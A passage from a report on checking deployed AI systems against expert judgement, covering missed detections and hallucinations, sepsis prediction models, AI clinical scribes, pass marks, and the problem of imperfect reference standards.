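# Checking a newly deployed AI system against expert judgement for missed cases and invented findings

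## Two kinds of error in a newly deployed system

Organisations now give AI systems work that trained people used to do alone, such as looking for tumours in medical scans, picking out relevant documents for a lawsuit, spotting faulty parts on a production line, or writing up what a patient told a doctor. Such a system can make two kinds of error. It can fail to report something that is there, which is a missed detection (a "false negative" in statistics), or report something that is not there, which is a spurious finding (a "false positive"). To learn how often each happens, an organisation has to compare the system's output with a judgement it trusts more, usually an expert's, on cases from its own work. Medicine has the richest record of such comparisons, and much of the vocabulary comes from medicine.

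### The four possible results

In the simplest kind of task, the system either flags a case or doesn't, and the case is either positive (the tumour or fault is present) or negative. The reference standard is the judgement or later outcome used to decide whether the case is positive or negative, such as a biopsy or the opinion of a panel of radiologists. Comparing the system's output with this standard gives one of four results: a true positive, a missed detection, a spurious finding or a true negative.

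Prevalence is the share of all cases that are positive. Sensitivity, which lawyers and computer scientists call recall, is the share of positive cases that the system flags, and specificity is the share of negative cases that it does not flag. People who work with the system see its output but do not know which cases are truly positive, so the predictive values matter to them. The positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of flags that are correct, and the negative predictive value is the share of unflagged cases that are negative.

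Suppose that 10,000 cases go through a system with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and that 100 of them are positive.

| | Positive cases | Negative cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 true positives | 495 spurious findings | 585 |
| Passed over | 10 missed detections | 9,405 true negatives | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The system finds 90 of the 100 positive cases and misses 10. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 negative ones, which makes 495 false alarms. Of its 585 flags, then, only 90 are right, a positive predictive value of 15%. A buyer who read "90% sensitivity, 95% specificity" on the product sheet might have expected something much better. The trouble is that negative cases outnumber positive ones by 99 to 1, so that a small error rate among the negatives produces more flags than a high success rate among the positives. In general:

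positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

With the same sensitivity and specificity, two in three flags would be correct if the prevalence were 10%, but fewer than one in fifty if it were 0.1%.

Accuracy, the share of all cases that the system gets right, is a poor guide when positives are rare. The system in the table has an accuracy of 95%, but a system that flagged nothing would score 99% while missing every positive case. Negative predictive value has the same weakness, since it is 99.9% for the system in the table and 99% for the one that flags nothing.

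### Omissions and hallucinations

The same two errors occur when a system writes text, such as a draft note of a medical consultation it has listened to. If the patient mentions a penicillin allergy and the draft leaves it out, that is an omission, the equivalent of a missed detection. If the draft describes the patient as a smoker when nobody mentioned smoking, that is a hallucination, a statement with no support in the source material. It is a hallucination even if the patient does smoke, because the system had nothing to base it on. If the patient gives a mistaken account of his own history and the draft records it faithfully, the system has made no error.

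An auditor cannot count the true negatives for a note, because they are all the false statements that it might have contained but did not. Specificity, negative predictive value and accuracy therefore cannot be calculated. The auditor can still calculate sensitivity (the share of the facts that belong in the note that it did record) and positive predictive value (the share of the note's statements that the source supports). To measure sensitivity, the auditor first has to decide which facts belong in the note, since any summary leaves out most of the conversation. A single mistake can count as both a missed fact and an invented one. If the doctor said 5 mg and the note gives 50 mg, the note omits the right dose and includes an invented one.

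### Why missed detections are harder to audit

An auditor can check a suspected invented finding by pulling up the flagged scan, or the sentence in the note, and asking an expert whether it is right. A missed case is harder to find because nothing in the system's output distinguishes it from all the other cases the system did not flag.

In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), the Royal College of Radiologists describes audits that show this difference. They check a system that looks for pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) on chest X-rays. In the simple version, staff collect every film the system flagged over some period and check each flag against the image and the radiologist's report. This gives the positive predictive value but not the sensitivity, because no one has looked at the unflagged films. In the worked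 example above, staff would read 585 cases and count the false alarms exactly, but they would not find the ten missed patients among the 9,415 unflagged cases. An expert reading unflagged cases at random would go through about 940 for each miss found, so estimating misses from a sample of them (elusion sampling) takes careful planning.

The College's more thorough audit partly solves the problem. Software searches all the radiologists' reports for mentions of pneumothorax, staff match these with the system's output, and an expert reviews the cases where the two disagree. This reveals the system's missed detections, provided that the radiologist caught them. But the protocol counts a case as a true negative whenever the system and the report agree that there is no pneumothorax, even if both overlooked one. Suppose the system finds 90 of 100 and the radiologists also overlook six of the ten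 that it misses. The audit will record four misses and a sensitivity of 96%, when the true figure is 90%. If the films that are hard for the system are also hard for people, which seems likely, this bias will always make the system look better than it is. The College says that the reference standard should ideally be pathology or the patient's final outcome, which would catch some of these cases later.

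### Why a developer's figures may not hold locally

A developer's published performance figures are not a substitute for checking a newly deployed system. The best-known argument for checking comes from a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, whose electronic records a large share of American hospitals use, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. It scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared these scores with the outcomes of 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system.

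Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these hospitalisations, or 7%. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model raised alerts for 6,971 hospitalisations and still missed 1,709 of the patients with sepsis. Its sensitivity was 33% and its positive predictive value was 12%. Its accuracy, calculated from these numbers, was about 80%, while a model that never raised an alert would have reached 93%. The model identified only 183 patients, 7% of those with sepsis, whose doctors had not given them timely antibiotics. These are the patients an early warning could have helped.

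Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. This measure is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. In the University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap to the two sides' different definitions and did not accuse Epic of a faulty analysis. Epic had taken its sepsis cases from billing records, which hospitals fill in differently, and had dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened. The model had in effect learned to predict which cases doctors would recognise as sepsis and when they would recognise them.

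According to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care*, Epic objected that the researchers had not calibrated the model to their own patients, had defined sepsis differently and had ignored two other studies of the product. The calibration objection is a fair defence of the model, but by raising it Epic also concedes the main point, since a model that needs local calibration cannot come with figures that hold everywhere.

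Sometimes the cause is more mundane than a dispute over definitions. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) tested a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants from ultrasound images. The model's area under the curve was 0.90 on its development data but 0.50 on new patients in a silent trial, in which it ran on live cases while clinicians could not see its output. The new patients were younger, but adjusting for age helped little. The main cause was the file format, as the original images were JPEGs and many of the new ones were PNGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the figure to about 0.85. During the failure the model flagged every kidney, giving it a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%, so a check for missed cases alone would have found no errors.

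### The sepsis model since 2021

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital system can tune on its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it during 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems. It did better than the original at every site, with an area under the curve between 0.82 and 0.92. To compare sites, they set the alert threshold at each one so that the model found 60% of sepsis cases. At those thresholds, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version.

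The model has improved a good deal, but most of its alerts are still false. Its performance also differs between hospitals. Reaching 60% sensitivity took a threshold score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that borrowed another's threshold could miss a quite different share of cases. Michigan's alerts were correct less often than those at MetroHealth in Cleveland (13% against 20%), even though sepsis was more than twice as common at Michigan, which should have made its alerts more reliable. This was because specificity was 83% at Michigan and 96% at MetroHealth. Sensitivity and specificity, which people often treat as fixed properties of a system, can also vary between hospitals because sicker patients are harder to classify. An earlier comparison of nine hospitals, summarised in the University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict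 depends on hospital factors*, likewise found that the original model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once.

Even these newer figures probably overstate the model's performance. Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice and left out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because the model cannot score them reliably. This removed 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as misses would lower the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%. The study's definition of sepsis also required that doctors had taken cultures and given antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treated is not counted as a miss, the same limitation as in the X-ray audit.

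The choice of definition also affects the results in other ways. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version silently on 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham hospitals and scored the same predictions against three standard definitions of sepsis. Depending on the definition, prevalence ranged from 1.2% to 2.9% and the area under the curve from 0.85 to 0.94.

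Epic's separate model for children has had a worse reception. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* reports on a study of 166,943 emergency visits in New York. The model identified 36% of the 189 sepsis cases, and 3% of its alerts were correct. The article adds that the negative predictive value was 99%, so clinicians could be nearly certain that a child without an alert did not have sepsis. This is true, but it is weak evidence that the model works, because sepsis occurred in only about one visit in 900 and a model that never raised an alert would have had a negative predictive value of 99.9%.

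As of August 2025, Epic counted 95 health care organisations using the second adult version and more than 100 still using the original.

### Evaluation, auditing and monitoring

The Royal College of Radiologists distinguishes three easily confused activities. Evaluation is meant to confirm, before or at deployment, that the system performs as expected. Auditing is a structured review, repeated at intervals, that compares the system's outputs with a reference standard. Monitoring tracks operational signs continuously or routinely to detect change over time, such as changes in the share of cases the system flags or how often staff disagree with it. By these definitions, the 2021 Michigan study was an evaluation, but it came after hundreds of hospitals had deployed the model.

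Monitoring takes little work because it needs no fresh expert judgement, but for the same reason it does not distinguish missed cases from invented findings. In the College's example, disagreement between the system and a department's radiologists over pneumothorax rises from 3% to 8% between one audit and the next. The system may be missing more cases or inventing more of them, or the radiologists may have got worse, and someone has to re-examine the films to find out which.

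## Setting the definition of an error and the pass mark

Two auditors can check the same output and report error rates that differ several-fold, because one counts sentences and the other counts whole documents, or because one ignores minor errors that the other includes. Before checking anything, an organisation should therefore write down the unit it will count, what makes an output wrong, how serious each kind of error is, and its pass marks, which are the highest rates of missed cases and invented findings it will accept. If it waits until the results are in, it will be tempted to choose a definition of error under which the system it has already bought passes.

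### The unit of counting

Suppose a patient's scan shows two tumours and the system marks one. It has classified the patient correctly but missed half the tumours, so its sensitivity depends on whether the auditor counts patients or findings. Counting patients makes sense if any flag leads a radiologist to read the whole scan again. If a surgeon will rely on the marks themselves, the auditor should count findings.

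Errors in generated text can be counted per sentence, per note or in other units, and the choice changes how alarming the result sounds. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by Asgari and colleagues in which 50 doctors checked 12,999 sentences from AI-written clinical notes and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. If each note had 30 sentences and hallucinations fell at random, 36% of notes would contain at least one (1 − 0.9853³⁰). Errors usually cluster in the same notes, so the real share would be lower, though still many times 1.47%.

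*Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) tested two commercial AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. It found 127 errors in 44 drafts, an average of 2.9 per draft, and 31 drafts (70%) had at least one.

Neither figure gives the scribes' sensitivity, because calculating it requires a list of the facts each note should have contained. In *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024) had two clinical experts list these facts for each of 14 simulated consultations and scored the notes against the lists. This method takes more work than reading the notes for mistakes.

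Rating the note as a whole is quicker. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025) rated notes from one to three on seven items, including accuracy, organisation and conciseness, and averaged the scores. All six products they compared scored good to excellent, although omissions were common. An average like this can't serve as a pass mark for errors, because a high score for organisation can offset a missing allergy.

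An organisation checking an AI scribe can reasonably use several measures at once: the share of required facts that are missing, the share of statements without support, and, for each kind of error, the share of notes with at least one serious instance. The last measure matters because clinicians sign whole notes. The organisation shouldn't compare a rate per sentence with someone else's rate per note.

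### What counts as an error, and how serious it is

Biro and colleagues sorted errors into four classes: omissions, additions (inappropriate or irrelevant information), wrong outputs (incorrect statements, such as one that linked the contrast dye to the wrong test), and irrelevant or misplaced text (correct statements that don't suit the clinical context). Text in the last class is neither a missed detection nor a spurious finding, so the organisation has to decide whether to count it. Across all four classes, product A made 66 errors and product B made 61. Excluding irrelevant or misplaced text widens the gap, with 62 errors for A and 46 for B.

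The written definition also has to settle the borderline cases that reviewers will argue about:

- **Reasonable inference.** A note may state something that nobody said but that any clinician would conclude. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by a scribe vendor's researchers in which accepting such inferences cut the share of flagged notes from 35.2% to 9.1%.
- **Facts in the wrong place.** If the allergy appears under "family history" and not under "allergies", some annotation schemes count an omission and others don't.
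- **Plans and retractions.** In one recorded consultation a doctor proposed a thumb splint, took it back in the next breath and chose a wrist brace, and the note recorded the thumb splint as applied. The doctor did say the words, but the note is wrong.

Severity grades keep a misspelt street name from counting as much as a wrong dose. Fox and colleagues used three: a critical error would plausibly change clinical action or safety, a supporting error makes the record worse without changing what happens next, and a peripheral error has no plausible consequence. Grading was fairly consistent. In two blind checks, clinicians agreed exactly with the original grade on 25 of 32 errors and differed by one grade on the rest. But when they disagreed, one clinician always graded higher and the other always lower. If the pass mark applies only to critical errors, such a tendency can decide the result,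 so the same people should grade the system's errors and those of whatever it is compared with.

A high score can also depend on a severity threshold that isn't apparent from the figure. One vendor published a capture rate of 90.2%, but Fox and colleagues point out that the vendor counted missing information as a defect only when it was major or critical.

### A census of three AI scribes

The most detailed evidence on how definitions affect error rates comes from Fox and colleagues, in a preprint from August 2026. They work at Composo, which builds tools for evaluating AI systems, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. They say they used no Composo product in the measurements, and they have released their prompts and all their verified findings.

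The researchers ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, A, B and C, and collected 565 notes. None of the consultations involved real patients. There were 57 recordings of British doctors with actors as patients and 45 simulated American appointments, and the researchers wrote the other 40. Scribes B and C processed replayed audio, while A received a transcript and produced two notes per consultation in different formats.

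An AI model, Claude Opus 5, searched every note for errors 12 times, 11 times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 important enough to pursue. Two models from different companies, Claude Opus 5 again and GPT-5.5, then compared each of these with the full transcript, under instructions to reject it if the note was at all defensible. A third model settled disagreements. This left 618 verified findings, which by one estimate amount to about 265 distinct errors, because several findings often describe the same mistake.

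Of the 565 notes, 177 (31.3%, 95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%) had at least one verified error. The share was 21.3% for scribe A, 40.4% for B and 42.3% for C, but these figures can't be used to rank the scribes because A received its input differently and supplied half of the notes. The error rates also depend on the mix of consultations, since 43.4% of the notes on the British recordings had a verified error, compared with 13.5% to 18.3% of those on scripts the researchers wrote.

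The largest group of findings (111) concerned allergies and medication. One note gave half the paracetamol dose that the doctor had specified, and another replaced the patient's ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Another 93 findings were invented names or sexes. Scribes B and C also invented physical examinations for telephone calls.

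These results may partly overstate the problem in ordinary use, because none of the scribes had access to a patient record, which would normally supply the name and sex. Without the invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%. But the count leaves out any error that the first model never proposed or that the two reviewing models wrongly rejected.

Clinicians checked only 33 of the 618 findings. A doctor among the paper's authors upheld 20 of 21, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 of theirs. That suggests most of the findings are real, but between them the two also accepted all 13 rejected candidates that the researchers had mixed in, so they turned down only one of 46 items. Either nearly everything they saw was a genuine error or they tended to agree with whatever they were shown, and the study's design gives no way to tell which.

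### How the review instruction changed the count

Fox and colleagues then had Claude Opus 5 review 115 of the notes, with their 1,295 candidate errors, again under a more lenient instruction. The model was to keep a candidate if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if the error was minor or arguable. The notes, transcripts and model settings stayed the same.

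| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates verified | Notes with at least one verified error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model settling disagreements | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing the instruction from strict to lenient raised the share of candidate errors verified from 9.3% to 79.0% and the share of notes that failed from 28% to 97%. The lenient review kept every error that the strict panel had kept and added 889 more. The choice of reviewer had a smaller effect. Under the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 failed about twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5 did.

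A pass mark of "errors in no more than 30% of notes" is therefore meaningless unless it comes with the exact instructions that reviewers will follow. On this sample, the scribes would pass under the strict panel and fail badly under the lenient review, even though the notes are the same. A buyer who is given a vendor's error rate should ask to see the instructions the vendor's reviewers followed.

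There is no independent standard for deciding which of the two instructions is right. The clinicians' verdicts on the 13 rejected candidates suggest that the strict instruction excludes errors that doctors would want corrected, but the sample is small, and the panel had itself rated all 13 as important. The lenient count is closer to how much correcting a clinician would have to do, while the strict count is closer to how many errors are hard to dispute.

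Another drawback of a strict instruction is that it affects the two kinds of error differently. The panel verified 24.6% of the candidates for fabricated content but only 6.1% of those for omissions. A reviewer can check whether a statement appears in the transcript, but whether a fact belonged in the note is a matter of judgement. A reviewer told to reject a candidate whenever the omission is defensible will usually decide in the scribe's favour. AI models are also poor at noticing omissions. In a separate check of 40 rejected omissions, the panel had rejected ten because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note.

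Differences in review standards may explain much of the disagreement between published studies over the share of errors that are omissions. Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors in the census, but 83% and 54% for the two products that Biro and colleagues tested and 86.3% in the study by Kernberg and colleagues. The products and consultations also differed, so review standards can't explain all of it. Still, an organisation that sets one pass mark for all errors and has strict reviewers apply it will mostly measure inventions. Separate pass marks for omissions and inventions avoid this, provided that reviewers have a list of required facts to check omissions against.

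### Ontario's approval of AI scribes

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes a competition that tested the accuracy of AI scribes without setting a pass mark for it. Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, ran the competition to choose which scribes doctors could buy as approved products. Vendors needed at least 371 out of 530 points. The accuracy of the notes was worth 20 points, or 4%, while a business presence in Ontario was worth 159, or 30%. A vendor could have scored zero for accuracy and still won approval.

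To test accuracy, Supply Ontario sent every vendor the same two simulated recordings. The vendors generated their notes offline and submitted them with a signed statement that the notes were unedited. The Auditor General pointed out that a vendor could have processed a recording several times or altered the result without anyone knowing.

Medical evaluators found inaccuracies in the notes of all 20 vendors that won approval. Nine of the systems fabricated content, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned, and 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six missed them in both. The report's chart counts only those six, so the C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026) later reported that 30% of the systems had omissions. Counting every system that missed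 details in either test would have raised the figure to 85%.

Supply Ontario rejected the recommendation to give accuracy, security and bias more weight, saying that its mandatory and scored criteria together already gave them enough. However, the mandatory stage relied on the vendors' own assurances. The agency said it would consider live demonstrations and agreed to set minimum thresholds in future, though it mentioned them only for security and privacy. Thresholds matter more than weights because, even if accuracy were worth 20% of the total, a vendor with inaccurate notes could make up the points elsewhere, whereas a minimum score for accuracy would rule that vendor out.

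Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, replied that doctors make the final decisions (CP24, 2026). He also insisted that the errors had occurred in testing and not in use with patients, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. That is true, but the test was supposed to predict how the scribes would perform with patients, and the province approved all 20 after seeing the results. Relying on doctors assumes that they will catch the errors, which also needs testing.

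Others objected that the results were old. In Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), the consultant Will Falk said that everyone knew scribes from 2024 hallucinated and that better generations had since appeared. Participants at the C.D. Howe Institute's meeting said the findings applied to tools in use through summer 2025, so the sources disagree about how old the versions were. The criticism is fair for the error counts, which provide little evidence about current products, and two recordings per vendor were too few to estimate an error rate at any date. But the tools' age doesn't affect the complaint about the scoring, which would have let through an inaccurate scribe of any generation. Doctors who use scribes, writing in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run*, thought the hallucinations had distracted attention from the more important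 finding, Supply Ontario's reliance on vendors' claims about themselves.

### Deriving a pass mark from harm

A pass mark can start from the amount of harm that the organisation is prepared to accept. An error in a draft note harms a patient only if the clinician fails to correct it and somebody then acts on it, or fails to act because of it. So:

highest acceptable error rate = acceptable number of patients harmed ÷ (number of notes × share of errors that survive sign-off × share of surviving errors that cause harm)

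In this example, which uses made-up figures, a group of clinics produces 50,000 notes a year and will accept at most five patients harmed by critical omissions and five by critical inventions. Suppose half of the omissions survive sign-off but only a fifth of the inventions. Biro and colleagues give a reason to expect such a difference: spotting an omission means remembering what the patient said, while an invention is there on the page. If one in 50 surviving errors causes harm, the pass mark is 5 ÷ (50,000 × 0.5 × 0.02), or 1% of notes, for critical omissions and 2.5% for critical inventions.

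Hardly anyone knows what share of errors cause harm, which is the weak point of this calculation. If it were one in ten, both pass marks would fall to a fifth of these values. The organisation should therefore calculate the pass marks for a range of plausible shares and record which share it chose and why. It can and should measure the share of errors that survive sign-off, because if it assumes that clinicians catch every error, the formula allows any error rate. Confirming that a system meets a very low pass mark takes a large sample.

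For a system that flags cases, the pass mark for spurious findings often depends on staff time. The system in the worked example at the start of this report raised 495 false alarms among 9,900 negative cases. If staff have time to deal with only 200, the false alarm rate must be 2% or less, and the system fails because its rate is 5%.

### Using the current human process as a yardstick

The other starting point is how often people make the same errors now. In *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, reviewers compared transcripts of 49 appointments at US Department of Veterans Affairs clinics with the notes 11 clinicians wrote. The notes left out most of the issues patients had raised, and nearly half of them contained information the reviewers could not verify. Some of that information may have been true, for instance if the clinician had read it in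 the patient's record.

A baseline error rate depends on how errors are defined, as much as the system's does. Reviewers in *Medical errors in primary care clinics* found documentation errors in 98.0% of 1,753 records, but they counted any inadequate history, examination or diagnosis. Almost any scribe would pass if a buyer used that figure as the baseline. The organisation therefore has to measure its own staff, with the same unit, reviewers, instructions and severity grades that it will use for the system. The census had no clinicians' notes for comparison, so it can't show whether scribes do better or worse than clinicians. Fox and colleagues cite one vendor's study that compared the two and found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same consultations.

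Measuring a baseline requires a record of what really happened. *Lost in transcription* filmed 135 surgical ward rounds with a small, visible camera and compared the discussions with the case notes. But people may write more careful notes when they know somebody will check them. *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* used some deception with its 12 physicians, and three withdrew over privacy when it was revealed. An organisation that records its own staff will probably have to be open about it and accept that the baseline may look slightly better than normal practice.

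The comparison must also be between notes at the same stage, because a clinician's note is a finished document, while a scribe's is a draft that somebody will correct. Suppose 3% of the clinics' current notes omit a critical fact and 0.2% contain a critical invention. If half of a scribe's omissions and a fifth of its inventions remain after sign-off, up to 6% of its drafts can omit a critical fact and up to 1% can contain a critical invention without making the finished notes worse than they are now.

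| | Critical omissions | Critical inventions |
|---|---|---|
| Pass mark for drafts, from acceptable harm | 1% | 2.5% |
| Present rate in finished notes | 3% | 0.2% |
| Pass mark for drafts, from the present rate | 6% | 1% |

For inventions, the human yardstick is stricter than the harm limit. A scribe with an invention rate of 2% would stay within the harm limit but double the number of patients harmed by inventions, from two a year to four. The clinics should use the 1% mark unless they think the scribe has a benefit that is worth the extra harm.

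For omissions the opposite is true, because they already harm 30 patients a year under the present process, six times what the clinics say they will accept. A scribe that leaves a critical fact out of 4% of its drafts would fail the 1% mark, but rejecting it would leave 30 patients harmed each year instead of 20. It seems better to approve a scribe that clearly beats the present rate and keep 1% as a target for later versions.

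## Obtaining an expert judgement worth comparing with

A measured error rate depends on the expert judgement behind it as much as on the system. If the expert overlooks a tumour that the system marks, the system's score gets worse. For this reason, reporting guidance in medical imaging recommends the term "reference standard" instead of "ground truth" where labels can be uncertain, according to *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026).

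### Four kinds of reference standard

| Reference standard | Cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The routine report or record | Staff time to extract the findings | It repeats one person's misses, leaves out what that person thought unimportant, and may reflect the AI's own output |
| One fresh expert reading | One reading per case | When expert and system differ, nobody knows which is wrong |
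| Several independent readings, with adjudication | Two or more readings per case, plus the adjudicator's time | Experts with similar training can miss the same things |
| A later outcome, such as pathology | Months of waiting, or an expensive test | It exists mainly for cases that somebody already suspected |

Suppose a check covers 1,000 cases and each reading takes five minutes. One expert needs about 83 hours, and two need about 167 between them. If the two disagree on a third of the cases, an adjudicator adds about 28 hours.

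*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) shows the limits of relying on a single reader. One of the researchers checked 132 verdicts from a panel of AI models and disagreed with five. The panel had been more generous in all five, but with only one human reader, the study could not establish whether the panel was too lenient or the researcher too strict.

A second reader and an adjudicator help sort real disputes from trivial ones. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), experts agreed directly on 326 of 500 answers to questions about the records of patients with a blood cancer. About three quarters of the disagreements that went to adjudication were between interchangeable answers or had no clinical significance, and only 8.4% were clinically significant. In a second group of patients, the researchers dropped 11% of the questions after adjudication. Dropping disputed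 cases is sometimes unavoidable, but the remaining ones are probably easier, so the organisation should report how many it dropped.

The Royal College of Radiologists accepts the radiologist's report or follow-up imaging as alternatives to pathology or the patient's final outcome. Later outcomes also have gaps. If both the radiologist and the system miss a tumour, the patient has no biopsy, at least until symptoms appear. And a tumour found a year later may have been invisible on the original scan.

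In software, the rough counterpart to pathology is running a program and trying to trigger a suspected security flaw. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *VulValidate*, had an AI agent try this on 35,849 functions (short units of code) that three public datasets label as vulnerable. The datasets base these labels on which code a security fix changed, so the labels are more like a routine report than an expert's reading. After human review of a sample, the audit confirmed 57% of the labels and rejected 19%. Another 22% stayed undecided after an attempted attack, and the agent got no usable result for the rest. A successful attack proves that a flaw exists, but a failed one may only mean that the tester tried the wrong input.

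An organisation can combine these standards by using the later outcome where there is one and independent readings for a random sample of the other cases. The routine report is good enough to find obvious problems, but not to show that a system meets a strict pass mark.

### Errors in clinicians' own notes

Developers often score an AI scribe by comparing its notes with notes that clinicians wrote for the same consultations. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion paper to their census of three scribes, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether such notes are good enough to serve as the reference. They had an AI model compare clinicians' notes from two public collections with the transcripts, list every discrepancy, and mark as material any that could affect how a reader understood or managed the patient.

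| | PriMock57 (British consultations) | ACI-Bench (American consultations) |
|---|---|---|
| Notes checked | 53 | 45 |
| Notes with at least one material discrepancy | 53 | 45 |
| Average material discrepancies per note | 10.7 | 7.1 |

Missing facts made up just over half of all discrepancies in both collections. Other notes turned a doctor's guess, such as "i think you've got a little contusion", into a firm diagnosis. If a clinician's note omits a fact, checking a scribe against that note would count the fact as invented when the scribe correctly records it, and would find no error when the scribe omits it too.

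The counts are probably too high. A single AI model did the checking under strict instructions, and the review standard greatly affects such counts. The PriMock57 notes are also deliberately terse, so the doctor may have chosen to leave out many of the "missing" facts. Even if only a quarter of the material discrepancies were real, each reference note would still contain about two.

Fox and colleagues instead built a list of required facts from each transcript, with a supporting quotation for every fact. They tested the method on 27 consultations for which the scriptwriters had already listed the facts, and it recovered 646 of the 650. But its lists averaged 42 facts per consultation against the scriptwriters' 24, so a further pass had to separate the facts that a competent note needs from those that merely add context. On real recordings, which were harder, the first version of the method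 produced unusable lists for 19 of 57 consultations, partly because it turned garbled audio into confident statements. A human reviewer building such a list should mark unclear passages rather than guess.

### How an imperfect reference distorts the score

Suppose 100 cases are truly positive and the expert finds 90 of them. The table compares three AI systems that never flag a negative case. The last column assumes that an adjudicator who is always right reviews every case where the system and the expert disagree.

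| What the system finds | True sensitivity | Score against the expert | Score after adjudicating disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same 90 cases as the expert | 90% | 100%, no spurious findings | 100%, no spurious findings |
| The same 90, plus 9 of the expert's 10 misses | 99% | 100%, 9 spurious findings | 100%, no spurious findings |
| 81 of the expert's 90, plus 9 of the expert's 10 misses | 90% | 90%, 9 spurious findings | 91%, no spurious findings |

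The system in the first row gets a perfect score because it misses exactly what the expert misses. The system in the second row is better but scores worse, because its nine extra discoveries count as spurious. In the third row, the measured sensitivity is correct because the system's misses are unrelated to the expert's. An imperfect expert can therefore make a system look better or worse than it is, and you can't tell which from the scores alone. *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999) makes the same point about diagnostic tests in general.

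Many organisations try to fix this by sending only the disagreements to an adjudicator, as in the pneumothorax audit described earlier. Statisticians call this discrepant resolution. It saves adjudication time and recovers correct findings that the expert missed, as the second and third rows show, but it leaves the shared misses in the first row hidden. The system's score also rises whenever the adjudicator sides with the system, and otherwise stays the same. Only a second look at the cases where system and expert agreed could lower it.

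The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has long been wary of the method. An appendix to its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* covers the method's problems. The Gray Sheet's *IVD Study Designs Warrant Consultation With CDRH Staff* reports that an FDA draft called it inadequate on its own for evaluating a new test against an imperfect standard.

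Studies of AI systems still recheck expert judgements only where the AI disagreed with them. In *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025), researchers reviewed 46 cases in which at least one of two AI models had disagreed with human annotators. The annotators were wrong in 10 of the 35 supposed errors by o3-mini and 13 of the 31 by GPT-4o. The researchers acknowledged that the annotators might also have been wrong where the models agreed with them. They guessed that this was rare, since agreed cases are likely to be easier, but they did not check any.

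That guess is least safe when people and AI systems find the same cases hard, or when a model has learned the mistakes in human labels. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a way to decide whether an AI model can replace human annotators, acknowledges shared errors as a limitation of every test that uses human annotations as its reference. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) rightly treats accuracy recalculated from adjudicated disagreements as a sensitivity analysis, not as a new accuracy figure.

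The remedy is to also give the adjudicator a random sample of the agreed cases, mixed in with the disagreements so that the adjudicator can't tell them apart. If the adjudicator overturns 1% of the sampled agreements, the organisation can assume that about 1% of all agreed cases are wrong. It should sample agreed positives and agreed negatives separately, because the negatives are usually far more numerous and contain the shared misses.

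### Why experts should judge before seeing the AI's output

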